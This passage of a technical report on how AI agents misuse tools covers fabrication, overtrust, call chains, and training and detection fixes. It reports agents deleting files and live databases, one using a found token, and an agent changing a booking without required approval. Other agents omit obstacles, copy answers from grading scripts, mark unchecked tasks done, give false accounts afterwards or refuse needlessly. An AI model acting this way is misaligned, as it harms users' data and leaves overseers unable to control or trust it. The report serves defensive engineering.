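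2. When the agent submits an answer, code extracts the main values. If the answer has none, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For a sum, average or count, code recalculates the figure from the returned rows and rejects a mismatch.
4. Code rejects the answer if none of its main values appears in any tool's output.
5. In the remaining cases, the stronger model checks only whether the agent has answered a different question.

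Across all faults, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama models gained most, possibly in part because the monitor called a stronger model for help, on average 6.4 times per run. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 points.

On partial data, the monitor lowered the fabrication rate only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without its last check, the one for changed questions, the rate was 40.7%. No error appeared in 224 of the 324 runs, so the monitor did not intervene in them. Recalculating the total doesn't help either, since the false figure of $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

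The check in step 4 can also miss errors. Code rejects an answer only if none of its main values appears in the tools' output, so an answer with one genuine value passes even if the others are invented. The check can also accept a genuine value that is attached to the wrong item. The lamp and the vase both cost 60 dollars, so it would accept 60 for either.

### Believing a tool that is wrong

A model can also faithfully report a false result. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with a web search, a code-running tool and a second language model whose outputs had been corrupted. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the false results from each tool, and 68.0% of those from web search. Some models wrote the correct answer in their reasoning but still gave the user the false one, usually without a warning.

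Stronger models are not necessarily more sceptical of tool output. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) examines agents that could consult a graph neural network, a program that classifies items partly by their links to other items. The agents adopted its output wholesale, and stronger models did so more completely. The harm from this did not shrink as models got stronger, because the stronger models could have produced better answers without the tool.

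To judge whether a model trusts a tool too much, a researcher needs to know which source is right. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, arranged this with 542 factual questions. They first asked each model for an answer from memory, then gave it a tool result that they knew to be right or wrong. Four small open models, trained to follow instructions, behaved like this:

| Model's own answer | Tool's answer | What the models did |
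|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept the right answer in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Right | Followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Repeated the tool's answer in 78.4% to 86.0% |

Two annotators read 120 responses in which a model had followed a tool's wrong output, and none mentioned that the tool disagreed with the model's own answer. These models have seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models. One 70-billion-parameter model did better, but still kept its right answer in only 21% of cases.

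A model that always trusts its tools won't ignore correct results, but it will copy wrong ones. Soni's finance prompt told models that the tool return "is ground truth" and forbade them to substitute a remembered value, so a model that copies every result does well on that test. Telling a model to be suspicious, however, can make it ignore correct results. When Varlamov and colleagues warned one Llama model that the tool might be unreliable, it kept its right answers 13 percentage points more often but followed correct tools 7 points less often. After a tool error, it also declined to answer 61 points less often.

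Their attempt to retrain a Mistral model shows when such a trade is worthwhile. The model kept its right answers 41.8 points more often but followed correct tools 27.6 points less often. Let w be the share of disagreements in which the tool is wrong and the model is right, leaving aside cases where both are wrong. The training improves accuracy only if:

w × 41.8 > (1 − w) × 27.6

This holds when w is above about 40%. Few developers would keep a tool that was wrong in four of every ten cases where it disagreed with a small model's memory. But the trade-off isn't inevitable. The same training improved a Gemma model on both measures, and *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* reports that prompting agents to verify results made them adopt false ones less often, while largely preserving their accuracy when the results were correct.

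A shop can set a different rule for each tool. A model's training data won't include this customer's refunds, so for order records the model should use the tool's value or report a failure. For a web search about whether the lamp's bulb contains mercury, what the model learned in training may be more accurate than the page it finds, so it should give both answers and point out that they conflict. Human annotators in Varlamov and colleagues' study generally preferred this to a model choosing one answer without mentioning the conflict.

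### Obstacles that the model leaves out

A reply can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose the shop asks a model to update prices in four files, and the model can't find the fourth. "I've updated the prices in the files" is true of three of them, but the shop will assume the job is finished.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this behavior titled "Blocker Deception".

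Tests may also make such behaviour look rarer than it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising an evaluation than its predecessor did. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If the model reports obstacles more carefully when it recognises a test, it will leave out more of them in ordinary use than it did in testing.

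Instructions can help after a denied permission because the model has already met the obstacle and only has to report it. They help much less when the model hasn't noticed a problem. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, an instruction to report unavailable data reduced fabrication after a denied permission from 15% to 6%, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%.

### Returning results that are hard to misreport

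Partial data therefore needs a fix before it reaches the model. The harness can check each result and add what the tool left out:

```
{"status": "partial", "returned": 1, "total": 2,
 "as_of": "2026-12-05",
 "refunds": [{"refund_id": "R-501", "item_id": "LAMP-1",
              "amount": 60}]}
```

**Explicit error states.** Code can detect most of the faults that Sethi and colleagues hid behind an "ok" status. It can check for a redaction mark, a missing field or text where a number belongs, and replace the payload with an error. To catch outdated information, it needs a timestamp and an age limit. Sethi and colleagues propose returning errors this way but did not test it. The nearest evidence is the payload experiment above, in which agents did much better with an explicit denial than with misleading data.

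An empty result needs more care, because it can be the correct answer. A tool should return different results for an order with no refunds and an order that doesn't exist. At Siemens, an error for the unknown station BOND-1 would have prevented the false report that the station had no failures.

The type of error also affects whether a model declines to answer. In Varlamov and colleagues' study, one small Qwen model declined after 89% of "service unavailable" errors but only 43% of timeouts. A Llama model declined after 88% of both, but after only 51% of permission errors. A developer should therefore test every error message that the harness can return, using the model that will receive it.

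**Completeness markers.** Turning every partial result into an error would throw away useful data. The first page is enough to tell the customer that the lamp refund went through, but not to give a total. A marker such as `"returned": 1, "total": 2` shows that a result is missing, so the model can confirm the refund without giving a total from incomplete data. Neither failure study tested markers, so a developer can't assume that models will act on them. It is safer to fetch every page in code before the model sees any, or to provide a tool that returns the total directly. A marker is still useful to a monitor, which could step in when a result is marked as partial.

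The harness should work out the marker itself where it can, because a tool that lost half its rows may not report the loss. A separate count of the rows in the database will reveal it.

**Answers that quote the record.** The model can write a reference instead of a number, and code can fill in the value:

```
The shop has refunded {R-501.amount} dollars for your {R-501.item_name}.
```

The model can no longer write 240 in place of 60, and the amount always appears with the item it belongs to. The model could still cite the wrong refund, so the customer should see the item's name. To keep the model from typing figures itself, the harness can reject any reply that contains an amount outside a reference. References don't prevent errors from missing rows, so the harness should also not fill in a total from a result marked partial.

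Confirmations can work the same way. The harness can block the model from writing "your refund has gone through" and show that sentence only after the refund function returns success. A stricter harness would first check that the refund appears in the shop's records.

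## Joining calls together: sequences nobody designed

Most requests take several calls, and the sequence can be wrong even when each call is reasonable. An unanticipated chain is a sequence of calls that the harness permits individually but nobody reviewed in that order.

Nobody could review them all. A model with 20 tools has 20 choices at each step, so the number of ordered sequences with four steps, including those that repeat a tool, is:

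20⁴ = 160,000

Different arguments multiply the 160,000 possible four-call sequences, and with ten calls the number passes ten trillion. Most of these sequences are pointless, and a model would never write them. But a developer who tests 200 four-call conversations has seen at most 200 of the 160,000.

### Four ways a chain goes wrong

The shop's tools can produce all four.

An output can have a different meaning in the next call. Suppose a customer bought the lamp as a gift, and it arrived broken at a friend's house. The order tool returns the billing address as `address_id`, but the delivery tool uses `address_id` for the delivery address. The model copies the value exactly, so a check that it came from the order record would pass, even though the replacement goes to the wrong house.

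A step can depend on an earlier one that failed. The customer now wants a rug instead of the replacement lamp. The call to cancel the lamp's delivery returns an error because the van has left. The model books the rug anyway, and the shop sends both.

Permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. The shop's partial-refund tool has a cap of 20 dollars per call. Three calls, each within the cap, refund the lamp's full price while the customer keeps the lamp.

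Finally, when a tool call fails, a model can improvise another route. Suppose a refund tool rejects a request because the return period has ended. The model also has a tool for sending gift cards, so it sends one for 60 dollars instead. The gift card tool doesn't check the return period, because its developer never expected anyone to use it for refunds.

### How errors add up

The calculation for tool searches also applies to a chain of calls. If each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, all of them succeed with probability pⁿ. With ten steps at 99% each, the whole chain succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). At 95% each, it succeeds about 60% of the time, so a model that gets 19 of every 20 calls right would still fail about four in ten of these tasks.

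The formula is a useful warning but a poor forecast, because the steps in a real chain are not independent. An agent that receives an error message can often correct its mistake. If it repairs a share r of its errors, the success rate per step becomes:

p + (1 − p) × r

With p at 95% and r at 80%, this comes to 99%, and the ten-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 60%.

Other errors repeat. An agent that has misread a rule will probably misread it again, so a second attempt adds little. An unnoticed wrong value also spoils every later call that uses it. That doesn't affect the chance of a flawless chain, but it increases the number of wrong calls in a flawed one. If each call has a 95% chance of being right, ten independent calls include 0.5 wrong ones on average. If every call after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 2.4.

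### Corrupted values in later calls

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope when part of a chain of calls breaks. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent has to search for tools as it works, and every task needs at least five different calls. In some runs, the researchers replaced tools on the route to the answer with faulty ones, but always left at least one working route. A faulty tool could return an explicit error, return a wrong value without warning (such as "tuna" for the status of a refund), or do a related but different job.

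GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of the tasks when nothing was blocked, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.36% when that route was the longest.

Silent faults did the most harm. Across the four models in this analysis, agents used the wrong value as an argument in a later call after 42.2% of the silent faults they met. The share was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. It was zero after explicit errors, but an error message contains no value to copy. Some agents still searched for tools that would have used the missing result. The benchmark rejects calls that take an argument from a faulty tool, but a harness that doesn't track where values came from would run them.

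The researchers also conclude that agents rarely recover once they leave a working route, because only 3.0% of failures came from runs that went off course, made progress again and then failed. That figure can't show how often agents recover, since it leaves out runs that recovered and succeeded. A stronger finding is that, in failed runs without blocking, 78.0% of unhelpful calls were made when the agent had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward. Giving agents up to five prompts to continue after a wrong answer raised most models' scores by less than five points.

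The models also ended their failed runs differently. Without blocking, GPT-5.4 gave up openly in 77.3% of its failures, while Llama-3.3-70B gave an unsupported value in 81.7%. Giving up is much safer than giving an unsupported value if the next step is a refund.

### A room change without approval

Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a test in which a traveller asks a support agent to change a 1,450-dollar hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. The test comes from ThinkingBox, a benchmark that checks the records an agent leaves behind. The open model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It also refunded money, marked the support ticket as solved and told the traveller the change was done.

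Changing a room, paying a refund and closing a ticket are all normal work for a support agent. The violation was a missing step, which neither a schema nor a search for failed calls would catch.

After further training, the model did not change the booking or the payments in any of the 20 attempts, although in one it missed a tag the records should have contained. Training made the violation less likely in this test, but the tool would still have accepted the change.

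### Three losses, call by call

Coding agents can run commands on a computer, so they can make far more sequences of calls than a shop assistant can. In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, agents destroyed files or databases with commands that were valid when they ran.

On 21 July 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the product manager Anuraag Gupta lost files to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. Gupta had asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly pointed out that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) and Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, give the sequence that followed:

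| Call | Effect on the computer | What the agent did next |
|---|---|---|
| Create the new folder (`mkdir`) | None, because the command failed | Continued as if the folder existed |
| `move` the first file | The file took the name of the missing folder | Moved the next file |
| `move` each remaining file | Each took the same name and overwrote the one before | Listed the old folder |
| List the old folder | None; the list was empty | Declared this stage complete |

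The agent checked the wrong folder. The old folder would be empty whether the files had moved successfully or been lost. Listing the new folder would have shown which had happened.

The evidence varies by step. Gupta published a session log, which the AI Incident Database calls "purported". Vanlightly read the transcript and describes the same order of commands. Gupta infers the overwriting from how the Windows `move` command treats a destination that doesn't exist.

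The agent gave a different account in its apology, which is quoted in a comment under *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, posted by anuraag2601. The agent said the moves had sent the files to "an unknown location". If Gupta is right, there was no such location, and anyone who relied on the apology would have wasted time looking for it.

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Its route can be pieced together from several accounts:

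1. During a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, the agent ran into mismatched credentials, as Cyber Security News reported in *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026).
2. It found a long-lived access token on disk, according to Abdelwahab, who wrote the account published by the hosting company, Railway.
3. It used the token to call `volumeDelete`, a command in Railway's programming interface that deletes a storage volume.
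4. Railway's interface ran the deletion immediately. The backups were on the same volume, so they went too.

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said the deletion took nine seconds. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, because one call could delete a volume and its backups without confirmation. Railway has since recovered the data.

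As in the gift card example, the agent improvised a route, but the stakes were much higher. Nobody had told it to delete anything, but the token gave it permission. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours. The programming interface had no such delay, so the agent didn't have to break that protection to get around it. Railway now applies the same delay to both.

The third loss began with a mistake by Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club. He wanted to put a second website on the same infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude advised against sharing it, but Grigorev didn't think separate setups were worth the cost. He then had Claude plan the new site with Terraform, a program that creates and destroys servers and databases, but forgot to supply the state file that describes what already exists.

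Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* lists two further contributing factors: a mode that skips permission prompts and an unpacked archive containing a state file. The agent then ran `terraform destroy` against the live database. That command removes whatever the current state file describes, which can be a few spare servers or a company's entire infrastructure. Fortune (2026) notes that users can set Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ask before it takes certain actions, but that some programmers prefer to let it act alone to save time.

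Agents' explanations after such incidents are poor evidence. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. The agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that the database couldn't be restored, but ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* recounts that the restore worked. The PocketOS agent wrote a "confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. The list may be accurate, but the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question, so it doesn't establish why the agent made the call. An investigator should reconstruct the sequence from command logs and the provider's records, and test any claim about recovery before acting on it.

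### Five ways to limit a chain

Each of the following would deal with the hotel booking differently.

| Limit | In the hotel example | Flexibility lost |
|---|---|---|
| A sequence fixed in code | Code requests approval, waits, then changes the room | Requests that don't fit the sequence go to a person |
| A state machine | The change stays in a waiting state until approval arrives | Developers must define the states and every permitted move between them |
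| A smaller tool set | The model has no tool for changing rooms | The model can't make changes that need no approval |
| Preconditions inside the tool | The tool returns an error unless the records contain an approval | Legitimate exceptions need their own rule |
| Scripts that can call only approved tools | One script can request approval and check for it, but nothing makes it do so | The model can't use anything outside the catalogue |

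A fixed sequence is the most predictable option because code chooses the calls, though the model can still interpret the request and write the reply. This suits common processes such as a standard return. It works badly for a customer who wants to return a lamp, keep a rug and change the delivery address in the same conversation, unless a developer planned for that combination.

Giving a model fewer tools reduces the number of possible sequences, though the calls can still come in any order. With five tools instead of 20, four steps allow 625 sequences instead of 160,000, but those 625 can still include three partial refunds in a row. Microsoft recommends giving an agent only the tools its workflow needs, but says it hasn't measured the effect. If the set is too small, the model may write as if it had used a missing tool, or use another one in its place.

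### State machines as tools

A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and allows only certain moves between them. In *The Art of Tool Interface Design*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) let a model operate state machines as tools. They tested this on the retail part of τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a shop's rules.

One rule requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any change to an order. A change therefore takes several steps:

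1. The model calls the tool with the details of the change.
2. Code treats this first call as a dry run. It checks the arguments and whether the rules allow the change, but changes nothing.
3. The state machine moves to a state that expects a yes or no, and returns a message for the model to present to the customer.
4. If the customer agrees, the model calls the tool again with `explicitly_confirmed=True`.
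5. Code makes the change and returns a summary.

The available tools can also depend on the state. The model receives only identity-checking tools until the customer's identity is verified, and then it receives the others, so no sequence can begin with a change to an unverified customer's order.

The success rate rose from 68.3% to 82.6% with GPT-4o and from 49.6% to 81.9% with Llama 3.1 405B, without further training. Those gains come from a package that also included tools that used a model to search for products and a method for removing clutter from the context, so they don't show how much the state machines contributed. Both models are also old now.

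The confirmation step is also weak because the model writes `explicitly_confirmed=True` itself and could invent it like any other argument. The state machine guarantees that a dry run comes first, but not that the customer agreed. To guarantee the customer's agreement, the harness would have to set the value when the customer presses a button.

The rule on addresses is enforced even less strictly. If a customer wants to change both the address and the items of an order, the model has to change the address first, because changing the items closes the order to further edits. Wu and colleagues instruct the model to ask about the address and, if necessary, pause the change of items, but a model that skips the question can still change the items first.

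### Scripts that join many calls

At the other extreme, a model can write a short program that makes many calls at once. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared this with separate calls on two sets of office tasks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company with shared services and 17 coworkers, and APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and corporate law. With typed tools, the agent could use only a list of tools with schemas. With a shell, it could run any command on the computer. In a further version, it could write restricted programs that called only the typed tools. The table gives average scores as percentages.

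| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools, called separately | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Restricted programs over typed tools | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| Shell alone | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |

The shell alone beat separate typed calls in all four comparisons and used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. Adding typed tools to the shell made no detectable difference. This is strong evidence that limiting a model to a catalogue can keep it from doing a lot of useful work, especially in jobs that span several applications. Some of the gap may come from the particular catalogue, because the 60 typed tools the researchers wrote for TheAgentCompany didn't cover everything the shell could reach.

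A shell isn't the best tool for every task. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) reports a test by the software company Braintrust in which agents answered structured questions about GitHub issues and code changes. Agents using SQL, the standard language for querying databases, answered every question correctly, while those using a shell got 52.7% right at more than six times the cost. An agent with both also reached 100%, and it checked its database answers by searching the files.

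The office study scored finished work and did not measure harm along the way. During development, agents with a shell took routes the researchers had not planned. Some took answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, and others read the simulated coworkers' files instead of contacting them. Mak and colleagues then blocked access to the grading scripts and encrypted the coworkers' information. In the final runs on TheAgentCompany, the most common failure with a shell was declaring a task complete without checking it. Agents with only typed tools more often left the work incomplete or ran into access errors.

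Restricted programs keep the model within the catalogue, but they were less reliable than separate typed calls. On TheAgentCompany, 65.2% of programs reported success, compared with 93.3% of separate typed calls. A program typically contained two typed calls, and two independent calls at 93.3% would both succeed 87% of the time, so bundling alone doesn't explain the drop. On APEX-Agents, 86.2% of programs reported success, slightly more than the same calculation predicts. A program that fails halfway is also awkward to repair, because any changes it has made stay in place.

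Scripts also leave fewer chances to step in. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes an agent that wrote a renaming script for one type of shell, which the computer then ran in another. The part of the script that built the new names produced nothing, so every file got the same name, leaving only one of about 883 photographs. A reply from Cursor's staff recommends first printing the full list of planned renames and checking that every new name is different. For a script, that works better than inspecting the commands one by one, because any single rename would have looked normal.

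Mak and colleagues recommend a shell where the system can isolate whatever the agent runs, and restricted programs where security rules require a fixed catalogue. Isolation has to cover credentials as well as files. A separate staging environment didn't protect PocketOS, because a token the agent could access worked on the live system.

### Preconditions that hold in any order

Preconditions inside each tool are the best starting point for state-changing tools, because they don't depend on anyone predicting the chain. The hotel's tool could work like this:

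```
change_room(booking_id, new_room):
    if this change needs approval
       and the records hold no approval for this booking and this room:
        return error "manager approval required"
    change the room
```

The approval must name the booking and the room, whether the call comes from a conversation, a state machine or a script. Otherwise, the model could use a manager's approval of one change to make another.

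The same method works for the earlier examples. The partial refund tool can add up previous refunds for the item before it pays another. A tool for moving files can return an error if the destination folder doesn't exist or already holds a file with the same name, and either check would have saved most of Gupta's files.

Such a rule works only if developers write it into every tool that can produce the result. A check on refunds doesn't limit gift cards, just as Railway's 48-hour delay didn't apply to deletions that bypassed the dashboard. It is therefore safer to put the rule as close to the records as possible. If the shop's payment system keeps one total for everything it has given back on an order, including gift cards, it can reject any payment that would push the total above the price, whichever tool the model used.

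## Changing the model: training, detection from internal activity, and steering

A precondition inside a tool stops a wrong call after the model has written it. Researchers have also tried to make models write fewer wrong calls, by training them further or by reading and altering their internal activity as they run. Reading and altering that activity requires access to the numbers inside the network, which a shop has if it runs an open model on its own servers but not if it rents GPT or Claude through an API.

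### Relign: training a model to hold back

Ordinary training data for tool use consists mostly of tasks that the supplied tools can solve, so the model rarely sees a case where it should not make a call. Xu and colleagues designed Relign to change that. It gives the model two extra actions, `ChangeTools` for when the tools don't fit the task and `TalkToUser` for when a detail is missing. If a customer asks for a replacement without naming the item, the model can call `TalkToUser` instead of guessing which item the customer means.

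The training has two stages, both built on 10,000 tasks from ToolBench, a large collection of tasks for real web services.

1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the new actions by example. The team left 4,000 tasks unchanged, swapped in unsuitable tools for 3,000, and removed a needed detail from the other 3,000. The model learned to answer each altered task with the matching action.
2. Direct preference optimisation then teaches the model when to use them. The model attempted the tasks, with ten sampled responses in each round, and GPT-4o sorted the responses into correct calls, extra actions and hallucinated calls. The training pairs favoured a correct call over holding back, and holding back over a hallucinated call.

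The team's benchmark, RelyToolBench, has 348 solvable tasks, 348 versions with unsuitable tools and 262 versions with a missing detail. Its reliable pass rate is the ordinary pass rate minus the share of tasks whose result depends on a hallucinated call. A second score, benefit-cost utility, also counts wasted calls:

utility = R − P_tool − P_hallucination

R is 20 for a completed task and 0 for a failure. P_tool is one point per unnecessary call, up to 10, and P_hallucination is 10 if the run contains a hallucination. A task completed with a hallucinated call can therefore score 10, while a failure without one scores 0. A shop that issues refunds should set the hallucination penalty much higher.

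| Model | Hallucinated calls | Reliable pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA 7B | 56.5% → 18.3% | 62.5% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% → 14.6% | 65.3% → 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.2% → 17.6% | 65.1% → 73.0% |
| GPT-4o, without Relign | 8.3% | 74.8% |

Most of the improvement came from learning the new actions. For Llama, fine-tuning alone reduced hallucinated calls to 23.4%, while preference training alone left them at 46.1%. Increasing the number of ordinary-task training examples from 1,000 to 5,000 raised the reliable pass rate, but hallucination stayed level or rose slightly. This fits the suspicion that models in The Reasoning Trap got worse partly because their training never rewarded a refusal. Relign also improved both task success and restraint, which adds to the evidence that improving one doesn't have to worsen the other.

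The size of the gains is less certain because the team altered the test tasks in the same ways as the training tasks, and GPT-4o both labelled the training data and scored the test. The gains were smaller on APIBench, the Gorilla team's benchmark, which was not used in training. With the right documentation supplied, Llama's hallucination rate on the TorchHub collection fell from 10.4% to 7.7%, and its accuracy rose from 86.1% to 88.9%.

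### ToolRLA: rewarding the whole call

Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, describes an assistant for investment advisers with 15 basic tools and five that combine several calls. It has three layers of defence against invented tools:

1. The system prompt lists every valid tool and its schema at each step.
2. Code compares the name in each call with a register of tools. If the name is unknown, the code returns an error that lists the valid ones, and the model can try again.
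3. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples show a model inventing a tool, reading the error and then choosing a real tool.

Invented tool calls fell from about 8% to under 1% on Liu's own test of 500 queries. Liu credits the three layers together, but the 8% is the rate after fine-tuning, so the model had already seen the recovery examples. The fall came during the reinforcement learning that followed, which scored the correctness of each attempt like this:

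R_correct = S_name × S_coverage × S_arguments

S_name is 0 if the attempt contains an invented tool and 1 otherwise. S_coverage is the share of required tools that the model called, and S_arguments is the accuracy of the arguments. The reward multiplies the three scores, so an attempt that calls every required tool with perfect arguments but also invents a tool gets 0 × 1 × 1 = 0. If the reward averaged the scores instead, the same attempt would get 0.67, and the model could offset invented tools with good arguments.

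Tool calls had an error rate of 15% when the scores were multiplied and 22% when they were added. A plain success-or-failure reward gave 21%, so the more detailed scores helped only when multiplied. Other reinforcement learning methods reward the final state of the records instead of the calls.

A final stage of training, on the limits of financial advice, made the assistant refuse too often, turning down 8% of requests unnecessarily. Liu reduced this to 1.5% by adding about 300 training pairs that favoured a helpful answer over an overcautious one. Training that teaches a model to hold back should include such pairs from the start.

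Liu can't release the test, so nobody else can repeat the measurement. Strict mode also blocks invented tool names without any training, so that part of the gain matters mainly to developers who can't use strict mode. Neither training nor strict mode prevents wrong values. Of 200 remaining failures that Liu examined, 39% had a wrong parameter value, mostly a badly formatted identifier or date, and 9% involved an invented tool.

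### Reading a wrong call from the inside

Each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from hidden states, such as whether a tool call is wrong. It adds very little computation because the model has already produced the hidden states.

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, took hidden states from the last layer at three places in each call: the first token of the tool's name, the arguments and the closing bracket. They averaged the states across the arguments and joined the three lists:

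z = [h(name), average of h(arguments), h(end)]

A small network f turns z into a probability that the call is wrong. If f(z) exceeds a threshold, the harness can block the call, ask the user or have the model try again.

To get labelled examples, the team removed the reference call from recorded conversations and had a model generate a replacement. They labelled the new call as hallucinated if its tool or arguments differed from the reference. The tools covered calculations in areas such as personal finance, health and shopping.

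The best result, 86.4% accuracy, came from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. This figure covers five kinds of error: a tool that doesn't exist, an unsuitable tool, an invalid argument, a missing argument, and an answer written without the tool. The team gave all five the same label, so we can't tell from the figure how well the probe detects any one of them. It is also unclear how the probe would catch an answer written without the tool, since such an answer has no tool name or arguments to read.

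| Model | Wrong calls caught | Correct calls passed | Accuracy | Accuracy of passing every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 97% | 86% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 82% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen 7B | 62% | 76% | 74% | 83% |

The last column comes from the number of correct calls in each test set. For Qwen, a detector that never flagged a call would have been more accurate than the probe.

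Healy and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which generates the same call several times and flags it if the versions differ. This method was 95% accurate for GPT-OSS-20B. They write that the probe catches more errors, but they compare the probe's average over correct and wrong calls (86%) with the simpler method's figure for wrong calls alone (79%). The probe's figure for wrong calls is 53%. The probe's advantage is speed, which matters for a live search but much less for a refund that can wait a few seconds.

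### What a detector is worth when 2% of calls are wrong

In the GPT-OSS-20B test, 24% of the calls were wrong. Suppose that only 2% of a shop's calls are wrong, which is 200 in every 10,000. Sensitivity, s, is the share of wrong calls that a detector flags, and specificity, c, is the share of correct calls that it lets through. If b is the share of calls that are wrong, the share of flags that are right is:

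s × b / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

If the GPT-OSS-20B probe kept its sensitivity of 53% and specificity of 97% on 10,000 calls, 200 of them wrong, it would flag 106 wrong calls and 294 correct ones. Only 26.5% of its flags would be right. Its accuracy would be 96.1%, lower than the 98% achieved by never flagging anything.

The usefulness of such a detector depends on what happens after it flags a call. The table uses the illustrative costs from earlier, 50 cents for a question and 40 dollars for a wrong call, and assumes that a question always exposes the mistake. For comparison, it includes a detector that matches the headline accuracy of 86.4% on both wrong and correct calls.

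| Policy | Wrong calls caught | Correct calls flagged | Flags that are right | Total cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | none raised | 8,000 |
| Ask when flagged (sensitivity 53%, specificity 97%) | 106 | 294 | 26.5% | 3,960 |
| Ask when flagged (both 86.4%) | 173 | 1,333 | 11.5% | 1,833 |
| Always ask | 200 | 9,800 | 2% | 5,000 |

The cheapest policy uses the detector whose flags are wrong almost nine times out of ten, because asking a question costs far less than making a mistake. If the harness used that detector to block calls instead of asking about them, it would turn away 1,333 customers with valid requests. A developer should therefore choose a threshold for each tool and for each response to a flag, such as asking or blocking, using the error rate in live traffic.

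### Steering: changing the activity itself

Steering adds numbers to a model's hidden states while it works, to push its output in a chosen direction. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, did this for the choice of tool. Their method, which later researchers call LinSteer, works as follows:

1. For each tool, collect two or three requests that need it.
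2. Record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and average them to get the tool's vector, v.
3. To move the model from tool a to tool b, add a scaled difference of their vectors to the hidden state h of a new request:

h′ = h + α × (v_b − v_a)

The factor α sets the steering strength. On a list of 15 invented tools, steering switched the call to the chosen tool for 56% to 78% of 210 pairs, depending on the model. Random vectors of the same length switched the call for at most three pairs.

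This is good evidence that the vectors influence the choice, but steering doesn't correct mistakes, because someone has to know which tool is right before steering towards it. The main version also changes only the first token of the answer, so it can't switch the choice from `get_weather` to `get_news`, because both names begin with the same token.

The vectors can also flag doubtful calls, since the model may pick the wrong tool when a request lies about equally close to two tools. Such signals are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a random wrong call is ranked as riskier than a random correct one, with 0.5 for guessing. Wu and colleagues' signal scored 0.74 to 0.79, but their own check undermines that result. Most errors fell in tool lists where at least two tools had example requests, and predicting errors from that fact alone, without looking at the model, scored 0.72 to 0.75.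 Within those lists, the signal scored only 0.51 to 0.63. Tests of other probes should check for a similar shortcut in the data.

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISMS, which combines detection with steering. It uses one probe to detect unnecessary calls and another to detect missing calls, and steers the model only when one of them detects a problem. Steering without the probes caused much the same trade-off as in *The Reasoning Trap*. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, it cut calls made when no tool was available from 42.0% to 2.3%, but correct use of needed tools fell from 76.7% to 58.1%.

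With the probes, unnecessary calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6% on average across six small models, and correct calls when a tool was needed rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. About half of that rise came from one Gemma model that had hardly used its tools before and went from 7.8% to 50.8%.

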